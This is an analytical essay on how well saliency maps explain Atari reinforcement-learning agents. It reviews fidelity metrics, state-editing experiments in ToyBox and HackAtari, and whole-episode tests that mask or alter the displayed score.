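A(I, a) = Q(I, a) − mean of Q(I, ·)

The Q-value includes the agent's estimate of how good its situation is, while the advantage leaves most of this out and keeps the preference for one action over the others. As a baseline, the researchers also tested maps made of random numbers. These are some of the average areas, with larger being better:

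| Game, output and fill | Black patch | Blur | SARFA | RISE | LIME (one of three versions) | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
| Pac-Man, advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Pac-Man, Q-value, noise | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Frostbite, advantage, noise | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
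| Space Invaders, advantage, noise | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

No method did well in every test. With black fill, black patches were best for the Q-value in Pac-Man and SARFA was best for the advantage. With noise, only RISE beat the random map on Pac-Man's Q-value, and no method beat it on the advantage in Frostbite or Space Invaders. The random map's lead in those last two cases is too small to mean anything, since the Space Invaders results had standard deviations of around 3 or 4 across frames. But the methods should have beaten it easily, especially since Huber and colleagues had tuned them on this same metric, trying 4,918 combinations of settings on a small set of frames.

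The fill explains much of this. When the researchers made the patches grey instead of black, the area for Pac-Man's Q-value rose from 0.54 to 2.98 in the noise test and fell from 3.08 to 0.32 in the black test, which is worse than random. Changing SARFA's fill from black to blur had a similar effect on its advantage results. A map does well when the test hides pixels in much the same way as the method that produced the map. Random noise averages out to mid-grey, which is probably why grey patches do well in the noise test. So a good result indicates that the map predicts the agent's response to one kind of damage, but is little evidence that it predicts the response to other kinds. An experimenter who checks a black-patch map only by blacking out pixels will trust it too much.

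The areas above 1 are also odd, because they mean that the agent gave partly uncovered pictures a higher value, on average, than the intact picture. In Frostbite, the area for black patches reached 5.65. Some of this may come from dividing by small original values, and the order of uncovering probably contributes too. A black-patch map ranks highest the regions that raise the estimate and lowest those that reduce it, such as enemies, so for much of the test the agent sees the first kind without the second. A large area is therefore partly a sign that the map has found regions that raise the estimate. The blur score squares every change, so it mixes the two kinds of region together, which may be one reason it does poorly here.

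### Why SARFA left the score dark

The methods disagreed most plainly about the displayed score, which only SARFA's maps left dark. Huber and colleagues saw this in maps for Pac-Man and attribute it to the difference between judging a state and choosing an action. The score is a good indicator of future reward, but under the rules of Pac-Man a player never needs to know it to pick the right move.

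In this invented example, Pac-Man is at a junction with three exits and a ghost in the corridor to the left. The table gives the agent's Q-values when the picture is intact, when the score is covered, and when the ghost is covered.

| Picture | Up | Left | Right | Average | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 20.0 | 19.4 | 17.6 | 19.0 | Up |
| Score covered | 15.0 | 14.4 | 12.6 | 14.0 | Up |
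| Ghost covered | 20.0 | 20.6 | 17.6 | 19.4 | Left |

Covering the score lowers every Q-value by 5. The advantages remain 1.0, 0.4 and −1.4, and the agent still goes up. A black-patch map, which uses the drop in the chosen action's Q-value, gives the score a 5 and the ghost a 0, even though covering the ghost changes the move. SARFA gives the score a 0 and the ghost about 0.42. Both maps are accurate, but only SARFA's helps explain why the agent went up.

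The agent's actions may still depend on the score. In this example, the values of the two best moves are about 20 and differ by only 0.6. If covering the score lowered "up" by 5.0 and "left" by only 4.3, the agent would turn left instead. When a network relies heavily on the score in its estimates, the score will affect close decisions unless it changes every action's value by almost the same amount, and DQN's training doesn't guarantee that.

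The rules of the game show that a good player can ignore the score, but not that this agent does. It seems right that SARFA leaves the score dark, partly because we would expect a sensible player to ignore it, but Huber and colleagues themselves warn against judging maps by how reasonable they look. The insertion results support SARFA's map better, because SARFA was best at finding the pixels that affect the advantage, at least with black fill.

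### Agents with separate outputs

A DQN agent combines the two quantities in its Q-values, but many other agents output the policy and the value estimate separately, so an experimenter can map each one. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, did this for Ms. Pac-Man using the blur method. In their baseline agent, an ordinary network without memory, the policy map was bright mainly around Pac-Man and the value map mainly on the score. They show this for an example frame, so it is more an illustration than a measurement. Still, the split matches the one Huber and colleagues' explanation predicts, in an agent trained by a different algorithm.

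That paper mainly studies an agent with built-in attention. At each step, the agent's memory produces four queries, each of which assigns weights to the locations on a coarse grid of visual features. The agent receives only the weighted sums, so the weights indicate which parts of the grid it uses. The earlier claim that the score matters for computing value was based on high weights on the score. The weights alone can't confirm that claim, because the same four sums feed both the policy and the value estimate.

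In the Ms. Pac-Man comparison, this agent's value map highlighted the paths ahead of Pac-Man instead of the score. The agent may have relied less on the score because it could have tracked its progress using its memory and its previous reward, which it received as an input. But the blur covered only the last frame, after more than 200 normal ones. As the previous section explained, such a blur can miss the agent's reliance on a steady counter that it already remembers.

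Mott and colleagues also tested the attention weights during play in four games by setting every weight below a tenth of the largest one to zero. The agents performed about as well as before, which is good evidence that they don't need the locations with low weights. The test doesn't show whether they need all the locations with high weights, and a score could receive attention without being much use. Each grid location also combines information from an area of the screen and can pick up more from its neighbours at every step, so it doesn't correspond exactly to particular pixels.

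### The score's share during training

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* follows agents through training, whereas the maps discussed so far come from trained agents. The researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. DQN and its variant QR-DQN learn action values, while A2C and PPO learn a policy and a value estimate together. At regular intervals, the researchers applied relevance propagation to the same 50 frame stacks and summed the relevance over the pixels of each labelled object, including the displayed score. They call an object's share of the total its "attention", although these networks have no attention mechanism.

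In Breakout, the shares of the score and the bricks fell early in training under all four algorithms, while those of the ball and paddle rose. This happened before the agents' returns had noticeably improved. In a custom version of Pong, the displayed scores had the largest share at first, then the ball, and later the paddles.

This early prominence means that a single map can mislead. A network at the start of training has random weights, like one whose weights have all been deliberately randomised, so its map can't highlight anything it has learned. In the same study, doubling the size of the ball increased its share at initialisation. Large, bright digits could also get a larger share this way. A tester who finds a highlighted score should therefore check whether it also stands out in the same map for an untrained copy of the network.

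The researchers then tested whether the attention shares matched the agents' behaviour. DQN and QR-DQN agents ended up with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. Recolouring the bricks wiped out almost all of DQN's and QR-DQN's return but left A2C and PPO largely unaffected. Giving DQN a smaller store of past experience to learn from reduced the bricks' share and made the agents more robust to recolouring, which strengthens the case that attention to the bricks and sensitivity to recolouring are linked. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the four algorithms.

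That last result suggests that these agents didn't need the score display to look as it did in training. It is weaker evidence that they didn't need the number itself, because recolouring can leave the digits readable. The researchers also measured return, which changes only if the agent's actions change. An A2C or PPO agent doesn't use its value estimate to choose actions after training, so the score could badly distort that estimate without lowering the agent's return. The shares can't show whether this happened either, because the researchers calculated them through a hidden layer that the policy and the value estimate both use.

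In the custom Pong games, blur maps and two gradient methods gave the agent's own score a larger share of the importance than relevance propagation did. The researchers suspect that when the paddle is near the top of the screen, the less precise methods assign some of the paddle's importance to the nearby score digits.

### From a faithful map to a strategy

Passing both of Huber and colleagues' checks is only limited evidence that a map reflects what the agent computes. The randomisation check can detect a map that ignores the network's weights, but a map can depend on every weight and still rank the wrong pixels first. The insertion metric tests the ranking, but it uses images that would never appear in the game. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes assigned a higher value to a completely masked screen than to the real one, so responses to such images are weak evidence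 of how an agent behaves in normal play.

A claim about strategy covers both which pixels matter and what the agent does with them over many steps. Suppose a faithful map of a Breakout agent highlights the score. The agent might use the score to keep its place in a memorised series of moves or to estimate how many bricks are left, or the score might affect only its value estimate. The map could be the same in each case, because it records the size of a change in one output at one moment. If someone set the display back by 100 points during a game, an agent that used the score to keep its place might repeat moves it had already made, while an agent whose value estimate alone depended on the score would play on as before.

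Fidelity checks help explain why an experiment contradicts an observer's interpretation of a map. Huber and colleagues point out that a prediction can fail because the map is inaccurate or because the observer misread an accurate one. If the map has passed the checks, a misreading is the more likely cause.

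## Testing a map's story by changing the game

When a saliency map of a Breakout agent highlights the area around a gap in the bricks, an observer may conclude that the agent is aiming the ball through it. From that conclusion, the observer can predict what should happen if the gap were somewhere else. Atrey and colleagues tested predictions of this kind by moving objects in the game instead of painting over parts of the image.

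### Changing the state instead of the picture

A mask gives the agent a picture that the game could never draw. It also leaves the game's state, the record of where every object is, unchanged. A ball under a black patch is still in play and will bounce as before.

Atrey and colleagues also object that a mask can't isolate a concept. People explain agents in terms of tunnels and nearby enemies, which are facts about the game's state, and several such facts can share the same pixels. The gap in the Breakout wall is a tunnel, a record of points already scored, and a dark area at a particular place on the screen. Blurring it disturbs all three, so we can't tell from the change in output which of them the network responds to.

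Their alternative is to edit the state and let the game draw the result. They sort the possible changes into three classes:

| Class | Pixels change | Game state changes | Concept of interest changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Yes | No | No | Blurring part of the screen |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | Mirroring the whole scene |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Teleporting the player to a new position |

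The term "fat-hand" comes from the causal modelling literature. It describes a change that is meant to alter one thing but also alters something else that matters, like a thick finger pressing two keys. Most saliency methods produce distortions, though Atrey and colleagues acknowledge that covering a whole object might fall into either of the other two classes.

Whether an edit is semantics-preserving or fat-handed depends on the hypothesis. Sliding the gap sideways leaves a gap in the wall, but it may change whether the ball can reach the gap on its next flight. The edit is therefore semantics-preserving for a claim about gaps in general but fat-handed for a claim about reachable gaps. Experimenters have to state the claim precisely before choosing the edit.

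### What the published claims rested on

Atrey and colleagues studied how researchers had been using saliency maps by searching 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of map. They found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of the papers. In all 46, the researchers treated the bright regions as the agent's focus, and in 40 they went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only 3 claims came with any further experiment. The survey dates from 2019, so it covers only early uses of these maps.

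Two of the three experiments came from Annasamy and Sycara, whose maps suggested that their agents had memorised positions. In Ms. Pac-Man they put an extra pellet right beside a path the agent had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Both edits are simple, and anyone can see the results by watching the agent play.

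The third was the report by Rupprecht and colleagues of a Seaquest agent that usually died by suffocating. Atrey and colleagues describe this check as gathering more saliency samples, but according to the passage they reprint, Rupprecht and colleagues ran the agent and looked at how it died. This is better evidence than more saliency samples because it doesn't depend on a map.

Some of the other claims would be hard to test at all. Zahavy and colleagues claim that their Seaquest agent shot at a diver it had "misunderstood as an enemy", which Atrey and colleagues call unfalsifiable. Part of this claim seems testable, though. An experimenter could count the torpedoes the agent fires when it faces a lone diver, a lone enemy and an empty sea. The claim would be wrong if the agent fired at the diver no more often than at empty water. If it fired at everything, we still wouldn't know that it had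 misunderstood anything, since wasted torpedoes may carry no penalty.

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in a fixed form:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For the tunnel, X is the bricks, R is the ability to identify a partly finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to send the ball towards it. The arrow marks a conjecture, because a bright region doesn't logically imply anything about what the agent has learned. This form separates what the observer saw (X and B) from what the observer inferred (R). It also shows when a claim leaves out B, in which case watching the agent play can't count against it.

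### Moving the Breakout tunnel

Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a set of Atari games that Foley and colleagues had rewritten so that every part of the state can be edited. An experimenter can move a row of bricks, for example, which the original games don't allow. ToyBox also gives the exact position of each object, so the researchers could average the saliency over a box around it. They trained agents with A2C on Breakout and Amidar for 40 million iterations each, using a standard implementation with default settings.

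In the original Breakout frame, the saliency map was bright around the tunnel. They mirrored the bricks from left to right, and in another version they mirrored the ball and paddle too. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels wherever they were, the bright region should have moved with the tunnel, but the original pattern did not reappear around it in either version. They then slid the bricks sideways in steps. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right of the screen, so they repeated the test with the ball and paddle at the far left, and the pattern still depended on the tunnel's location. They give these results as pictures and curves without effect sizes, so it is difficult to say how much saliency the tunnel lost.

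The cleanest of these tests is to mirror the whole scene, including the ball's sideways velocity and the earlier images in the frame stack. If an agent plays in a perfectly symmetrical way, its logits in the mirrored scene are the same as before with "left" and "right" swapped. Swapping two actions doesn't change the blur score, as the previous section showed, so the agent's map of the mirrored scene should be the mirror image of its original map. If it isn't, the agent doesn't play symmetrically, so it can't be using a concept of a tunnel that works equally well on both sides of the screen.

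Mirroring only the bricks is less decisive. An agent that aims the ball might reasonably be less sensitive to a tunnel the ball can't reach for several bounces, so its map could change even if its concept of a tunnel didn't depend on position.

The experiment shows that the tunnel's presence and its position relative to the ball and paddle aren't enough to produce the saliency, but they may still be necessary. Perhaps the region lights up only when there is a tunnel and it is on the right. Atrey and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that neither is responsible for the saliency. In their caption, they write more carefully that the aiming hypothesis "does not hold for all possible tunnels".

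An agent could still aim at some of the tunnels. If it usually digs on the same side, it will have had little practice with tunnels elsewhere. The later layers of its network also have separate weights for different parts of the screen, so what it learns about a gap on the right may not carry over to a gap on the left. Nikulin and colleagues, another team in the survey, suggested even more simply that one of their agents just hit the ball towards places it had hit before.

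To distinguish these possibilities, the experimenter has to measure where the ball goes. One way is to start many games from edited states, with the gap on either side, and count how often the ball arrives there within the next few returns. The same games with the gap filled in would show how often the ball arrives there anyway. These are invented results for 100 games of each kind:

| Position of the gap | Ball arrives, gap open | Ball arrives, gap filled in |
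|---|---|---|
| Right | 61 | 20 |
| Left | 22 | 20 |

This agent aims only to the right. Its saliency might well fade as the tunnel moves left, much as saliency did in the real experiment. An agent that never aims would have similar counts in every cell, but its saliency could fade the same way. The published result rules out a general concept of a tunnel, at least for the agent tested, but it can't distinguish between these two agents because the experiment measured saliency, not aim.

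### Enemies that stay equally bright

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player has to travel along every passage on a board while avoiding five enemies. Atrey and colleagues thought enemies looked brighter on the maps when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them.

They first checked whether the impression was right. Over 1,000 frames of one episode, they recorded each enemy's distance from the player and its saliency, which they measured by object masking. They counted distance as horizontal plus vertical pixels. Then they edited the game, moving salient enemies closer to the player or further away, and measured the saliency again. If closeness makes an enemy salient, the correlation between distance and saliency should be negative. The table gives the correlations for object masking and for local blur, which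 they report in an appendix:

| Enemy | Object masking, watching | Object masking, editing | Blur, watching | Blur, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The correlation of −0.298 for the second enemy is almost certainly a misprint for −0.03. The paper gives it a p-value of 0.35, but a correlation of −0.298 over 1,000 frames would have a p-value very close to zero.

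The object masking results mostly don't support this impression. Only the fourth enemy has a clear correlation in the expected direction, and the third has a weaker one in the opposite direction. Editing the distances had no detectable effect on any of the five. Atrey and colleagues take this as an example of people seeing a pattern that isn't there.

The blur maps fit this conclusion less well. Atrey and colleagues say that these maps showed no correlation either, but all five correlations from watching are negative and highly significant. Consecutive frames resemble each other, so such p-values overstate the evidence. Still, closer enemies did tend to be somewhat brighter in these maps.

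The edited games are better evidence that distance doesn't cause the saliency. With blur, only the first enemy's saliency changed in the expected direction, with a p-value of 0.01. For the other four, the published correlations and p-values imply samples of roughly 100 frames each. A test on that few frames would miss a real correlation of −0.2 about half the time. So the experiment rules out a strong effect of distance on saliency, but not a modest one.

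Even a precise result of zero wouldn't show that the agent ignores nearby enemies. Distance in pixels is a crude measure in a maze, because an enemy in the next passage may be close on the screen but far away by any route it can take. The agent may also respond to enemies only within a few steps, and a linear fit over the whole board would dilute that effect. The claimed behaviour, avoiding collisions, is simple to test directly by placing an enemy a few steps ahead of the player and recording whether the player turns away.

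### How far the results reach

Atrey and colleagues call their choice of model arbitrary and say that their contribution is the testing method, not the explanation of any particular agent. Other A2C agents, or agents trained by another algorithm, might respond differently to tunnels. They also note that an agent may divide up the game in a way that doesn't match our concepts at all.

Atrey and colleagues used feed-forward agents, which kept no memory from one input to the next. They expect the method to work poorly for repeated edits to a game while an agent with memory is playing. The agent would carry information from before each edit, the same problem that arose earlier with blurring a single frame.

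Both games are also deterministic, so a change in play after an edit can't be due to chance events in the game. But an agent trained on a deterministic game may have seen only a narrow range of states, and an edited state may be unlike any of them, even though the game can draw it. Editing the state therefore avoids unnatural pictures but doesn't entirely remove the effect of unfamiliar input.

### Pong and the opponent's paddle

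In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that slide up and down. The computer opponent moves its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. This keeps the paddle at about the same height as the ball nearly all the time, so an agent can find the ball's height by looking at either the ball or the opponent's paddle.

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolkit for modifying Atari games and includes a Pong map that highlights the ball and both paddles. Earlier work from the same group had found that Pong agents couldn't catch the ball once the researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved. The map still seems consistent with competent play, because a sensible player might look at all three objects.

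To test this, they created a variation called Lazy Enemy, in which the opponent's paddle stays still after returning the ball until the agent has hit it back. The ball flies towards the agent as usual and the opponent is no stronger, but the position of its paddle no longer indicates where the ball is. An agent trained with PPO on the ordinary game scored an average of 16.0 there but −12.6 on Lazy Enemy, on a scale from −21 (total defeat) to 21 (perfect win).

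Other agents trained on the variation from the start reached 18.1, so the variation is no harder to learn. Kangaroo, where the player is supposed to rescue a baby kangaroo, shows why this control matters. Removing the monkeys and coconuts reduced PPO's score from 1,838 to 0, but agents trained on that version also scored 0. Delfosse and colleagues found that PPO agents earned most of their points by punching monkeys, so the edit removed their main source of reward. The score of 0 indicates that the original agents never learned to reach the baby, but it isn't evidence that they relied on a misleading cue.

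The map of the Pong agent correctly marked the opponent's paddle. The mistake was to assume that the agent used the paddle to decide where to place a shot, as a good player might. The agent apparently used it to find the ball.

The frozen paddle may simply have confused the agent, since in ordinary play the opponent's paddle rarely stays still at one height while the ball passes at another. A better test would place the opponent's paddle a fixed distance too low as the ball approaches. An agent that uses that paddle to find the ball should then place its own too low by a similar amount, whereas a confused agent should miss in no particular direction. Until someone runs this test, reliance on the opponent's paddle is the most likely explanation, particularly since hiding the opponent also made the agents miss.

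### Making the games easier

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to many more games and agents using HackAtari. While ToyBox rewrites the games, HackAtari runs the original program and overwrites values in the console's working memory at each step, so the program draws the edited scene itself. By 2025 it had more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

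Blüml and colleagues wanted variations that make a game easier, or at least no harder, for a person. An agent that fails at a harder game may only lack skill, but failure at an easier one suggests it learned something other than the intended task. They tested DQN and three of its variants, PPO, and IMPALA, which trains a larger network on games played in parallel. Nearly all the agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games. The tests covered 32 variations of 17 games, with 30 episodes of each.

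They also recruited people online to play 15 of the games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15. The study reports 160 people who finished and 128 in the final analysis, although one passage gives the number as 134. These are some of the average scores before and after the change:

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
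|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, Lazy Enemy | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved by 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Seaquest, enemies removed | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
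| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

To compare games, Blüml and colleagues subtract what a random player would score and express the change as a fraction of the original result:

PC = ((M′ − R′) − (M − R)) / |M − R|

M is the player's score on the original game, R is the random player's score, and M′ and R′ are the corresponding scores on the variation. A random player scores −20.6 on both versions of Pong. DQN's change is (5.6 − 39.6) / 39.6, a drop of 86%. IMPALA's drop is about 10%, and the uncertainty ranges of its two scores overlap.

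So an agent doesn't have to rely on the opponent's paddle. The other three agents, all variants of DQN, lost heavily on Lazy Enemy, so IMPALA was the only one of the six that didn't. A PPO agent whose input showed the game's objects without the background fell from 18 to 12, a much smaller loss than ordinary PPO's. But IMPALA did badly in most of the other games, losing more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 that people played.

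People improved in 13 of the 15 games. Their score fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the new maze isn't obviously simpler. The comparison favors people in some ways. Everyone played the variation last, after the most practice, and could keep learning as they played, which the agents could not. A sample instruction page from the Freeway test even states that all the cars are stopped. Most of these people were also beginners, whose scores had little room to fall. In Pong, their three extra points count as a 55% improvement under the formula, although they still lost badly. But the comparison only needs to show that the variations aren't harder for people, and it does so for most of the games.

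Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. I think their results support a weaker claim, that the agents often fail after changes that hardly trouble people. The reason for the failure differs from game to game. Removing the enemies in Seaquest, like removing the monkeys in Kangaroo, takes away the targets that agents learn to attack for points. Colouring the paddle and ball red in Breakout doesn't change the rules or rewards, so the collapse in performance there shows that the agents depend on colour.

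The details of an edit can matter a lot, as in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road. PPO's score fell from 31 to 7.6 when all the cars stopped, but rose to 39 in another version that also stopped every car, apparently at the edge of the road. So stopping the cars doesn't fully explain the drop, and where they stop seems to matter more. Someone who tested only one version could have reached the opposite conclusion about the agent from someone who tested only the other.

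### Lives, time and oxygen

HackAtari can also change several quantities that games display. The 2025 list includes unlimited lives in six games, unlimited time in three, and unlimited oxygen in Seaquest and in the diving game Name This Game. Other changes recolour the status display in Frostbite and remove the radar in Chopper Command. None of these changes are among the 32 variations that Blüml and colleagues tested, and nothing on the list hides or alters a displayed score. Delfosse and colleagues used Seaquest with unlimited oxygen to train agents in separate skills, not to test whether an agent reads the oxygen bar.

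Giving the agent unlimited oxygen would be a poor test of whether it relies on the oxygen bar. This keeps the bar full but also removes the danger of suffocating, so an agent that stopped surfacing for air would be playing correctly. An experimenter has to separate the bar from the oxygen supply, for example by keeping the bar full while the oxygen still runs out. An agent that depends on the bar should then stay underwater and suffocate.

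A memory edit can test whether an agent uses a counter only if the game stores a value that controls the display and nothing else. Delfosse and colleagues found the opponent's position in Pong in two places in memory. Only one of them controlled the paddle. Overwriting the other had no lasting effect, because the game replaced the value at the next step. If the game draws the bar directly from the value that decides when the submarine suffocates, the experimenter has to rewrite the game or paint over the picture. The next section describes an experiment in which Atrey and colleagues used their rewritten Amidar to change the displayed score during play.

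## Hiding or changing a counter while the agent plays

A single-frame test ends when the network produces its output. In a whole-episode test, the agent acts on that output, and the action affects what the agent receives next. The experimenter keeps the mask or alteration in place throughout the episode and measures the agent's behaviour and return.

### How a small effect grows or disappears

Covering a counter can change few of an agent's actions and still greatly reduce its return. Suppose that a game lasts up to 200 steps and pays one point for every step the player survives, and that covering the counter gives the agent a 2% chance of making a fatal error on each frame but changes nothing else. A single-frame test on recorded play would find the usual action on 98% of frames. In full games, the agent would survive all 200 steps only about 1.8% of the time (0.98²⁰⁰), and its average return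 would fall from 200 to about 48.

Covering another part of the screen changes about 60 of the agent's 200 actions (30%), but only when the action makes no difference, such as small paddle movements while the ball is flying away. The return stays at 200, yet the share of changed actions makes this harmless mask look fifteen times worse than the fatal one.

A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, gives the exact relation between changed actions and changed return (with no discounting):

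return with the mask − return without it = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ], where A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the true expected return from state s if the agent plays on without the mask, and Q(s, a) is the same return if it first takes action a. A harmless change adds 0 to the sum, and a fatal one subtracts all the return the agent would still have earned. The states and actions in the sum come from the masked agent's own games. A recording of normal play may not contain those states, so a tester couldn't calculate the loss from it even if they knew how much every error in the recording would reduce the return.

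The 2% is also only an average. All the errors could fall in 2% of the games, with the other 98% ending normally. But a single-frame test would also give 2% if every game contained the same four dangerous frames, such as the approach to one junction, and ended there.

A mask's effect can also shrink, because an agent that still receives the rest of the screen can correct itself. Suppose a mask makes the agent move the paddle one pixel too far left at every step, but the agent also removes a fifth of its existing error at each step. The error follows e′ = 0.8e + 1 and settles at 5 pixels. If the paddle extends 8 pixels on either side of its centre, the agent still returns every ball. Without the correction, the error would reach 8 pixels after eight steps.

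### The displayed score in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues tested the displayed score over whole episodes in their rewritten version of Amidar. In their agent's saliency maps, the score was often as bright as the player's figure. They suggested that the agent might have learned to associate a rising score with more reward or, since Amidar is deterministic, might have built a lookup table that links each score to an action. They tested the claim that the agent uses the score to guide its movement around the board, and so follows similar paths in every game.

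They altered the display in four ways:

| Alteration | What the display does |
|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | Returns to 0 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Random | Changes to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Fixed | Shows one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game |
| Decremented | Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 points at every step |

They averaged 50 samples over the first 1,000 steps, recording the accumulated reward and the average saliency in a 25 × 15 pixel box around the score. If the agent died early, they carried its last accumulated reward forward and set the saliency to zero for the remaining steps.

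Under all four alterations, the agent's accumulated reward differed from that in the ordinary game, typically because the agent died early. The losses varied in size, and Atrey and colleagues single out the two irregular displays, the resets and the random numbers, as the ones that degraded performance. They plot the losses as curves without listing the values. The saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as in the ordinary game. They conclude that saliency underdetermines behaviour, since similar maps accompanied quite different results.

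The experiment supports the simplest reading of the map, that the displayed score affects how this agent plays. But the map didn't show which changes to the score would make the agent play worse, or how much worse.

The results are harder to reconcile with a strict lookup table. An agent that used the exact score to keep its place should get lost when the display freezes or starts at 3,000, far above the range of the other false scores, but the irregular displays apparently hurt performance more. The decremented score isn't a clean test, though, because at more than 3 points a step it reaches zero before the 1,000 steps are over, and on the way it passes through familiar numbers in the wrong order.

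Alternatively, the jumps themselves may have disturbed the agent, since a real score doesn't jump to an unrelated number. With four images in the frame stack, each jump stays visible for three steps, so a display that jumps every 12.5 steps on average would affect about a quarter of the agent's inputs. Making another part of the screen flicker at the same rate would have tested this.

### A disagreement about significance

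Atrey and colleagues also calculated how closely the change in reward followed the change in saliency over the 1,000 steps. Their text gives correlations from 0.041 to 0.274 for object masking, "yielding insignificant p-values for all but one intervention". Their appendix lists these values, along with those for local blur:

| Alteration | Object masking, r | p-value | Blur, r | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
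| Intermittent reset | 0.274 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | −0.10 | 0.0015 |
| Random | 0.142 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| Fixed | 0.041 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.44 |
| Decremented | 0.119 | 0.00015 | −0.09 | 0.0067 |

For object masking, three of the four correlations are significant at the usual 0.05 level, all but the one for the fixed score. The sentence in the text reverses this, probably because of a wording mistake.

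Correlations this weak can be significant because the test depends on the number of observations, n, as well as on the correlation, r:

t = r √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

The published p-values match n = 1,000, so the calculation treated each time step as a separate observation. With that many observations, any correlation beyond about ±0.06 is statistically significant. A correlation of 0.119 gives t = 3.8 and a tiny p-value, although it accounts for only 1.4% of the variation (r²). Even the largest correlation, 0.274, accounts for only 7.5%. The p-value measures how surprising the correlation would be if there were no association. It doesn't measure whether the association is strong enough to matter.

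The p-values are also too small, as they were for the enemies in Amidar, because neighbouring steps are not independent. If the correlation between neighbouring steps were 0.95 in both series, 1,000 steps would carry about as much information as 51 independent ones, and a correlation would have to exceed about 0.28 to be significant, which none of the four does.

The treatment of dead agents could also create some correlation. After a death, saliency is zero by definition and accumulated reward stops rising, so both fall below their values in the ordinary game at the same time. Computing one reward difference and one saliency difference over the whole game for each pair of runs would avoid both problems. The conclusion that saliency is a poor guide to the loss of reward depends on how weak the correlations are, so the error about significance doesn't undermine it.

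### Separating the causes of a drop

Masking a counter can lower an agent's return for at least three reasons. The agent may have lost information it was using, the masked picture may be unfamiliar to it, or early errors may have led it into states where it plays badly even with a normal display. A tester can tell these causes apart by running a few additional test conditions.

Every altered run should have an unaltered partner that starts from the same saved state and uses the same random numbers for both the game and the agent's choice of actions. If returns have a standard deviation of 100 and partners' returns have a correlation of 0.8, the difference between partners has a standard deviation of 63, compared with 141 for unrelated runs, so the paired test needs only a fifth as many runs for the same precision. The saved states should come from many points in many games, because restarting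 a deterministic game from a single state may only repeat the same few events.

The mask has to be one fixed rectangle that covers the counter in every image of the frame stack. It is safest to paint the mask onto the agent's input after the game has drawn the screen. Atari emulators normally calculate the reward from the score stored in memory, so a tester who overwrites the stored score may change the measured return directly.

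As a control, the tester covers an area of the same size, with the same fill, somewhere the screen holds nothing a player needs. If this costs as much return as covering the counter, the agent is probably reacting to the rectangle. The control isn't perfect, because a network can be more sensitive to strange shapes in one part of the screen than in another. Changing what the display shows gives a second check that doesn't depend on location. These are invented average returns for an agent whose score display was altered for whole games:

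| What the agent receives | What stays normal | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screen | Everything | 200 |
| Blank rectangle elsewhere | The score | 195 |
| Blank rectangle over the score | Nothing about the score | 120 |
| Score frozen at its starting value | The look of the digits | 115 |
| Score borrowed from another game, same step | The digits, their changes and the approximate time | 196 |
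| Score borrowed from another game, different step | The digits and their changes | 110 |

Placing the rectangle elsewhere on the screen does little harm, so unfamiliar shapes in general don't explain the drop to 120. Scores borrowed from other games look ordinary, and they do harm only when they come from a different point in the game. This agent is therefore using the score as a clock, and it doesn't need to know how many points it has earned in the current game.

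If the blank rectangle over the score reduced the return to 120 but every frozen or borrowed score left it near 200, the most likely cause would be the unfamiliar-input effect. If the borrowed scores lowered the return but the blank did not, the agent would be using the score when it is visible but playing just as well when it is hidden. An experimenter who used only a blank would miss this dependence.

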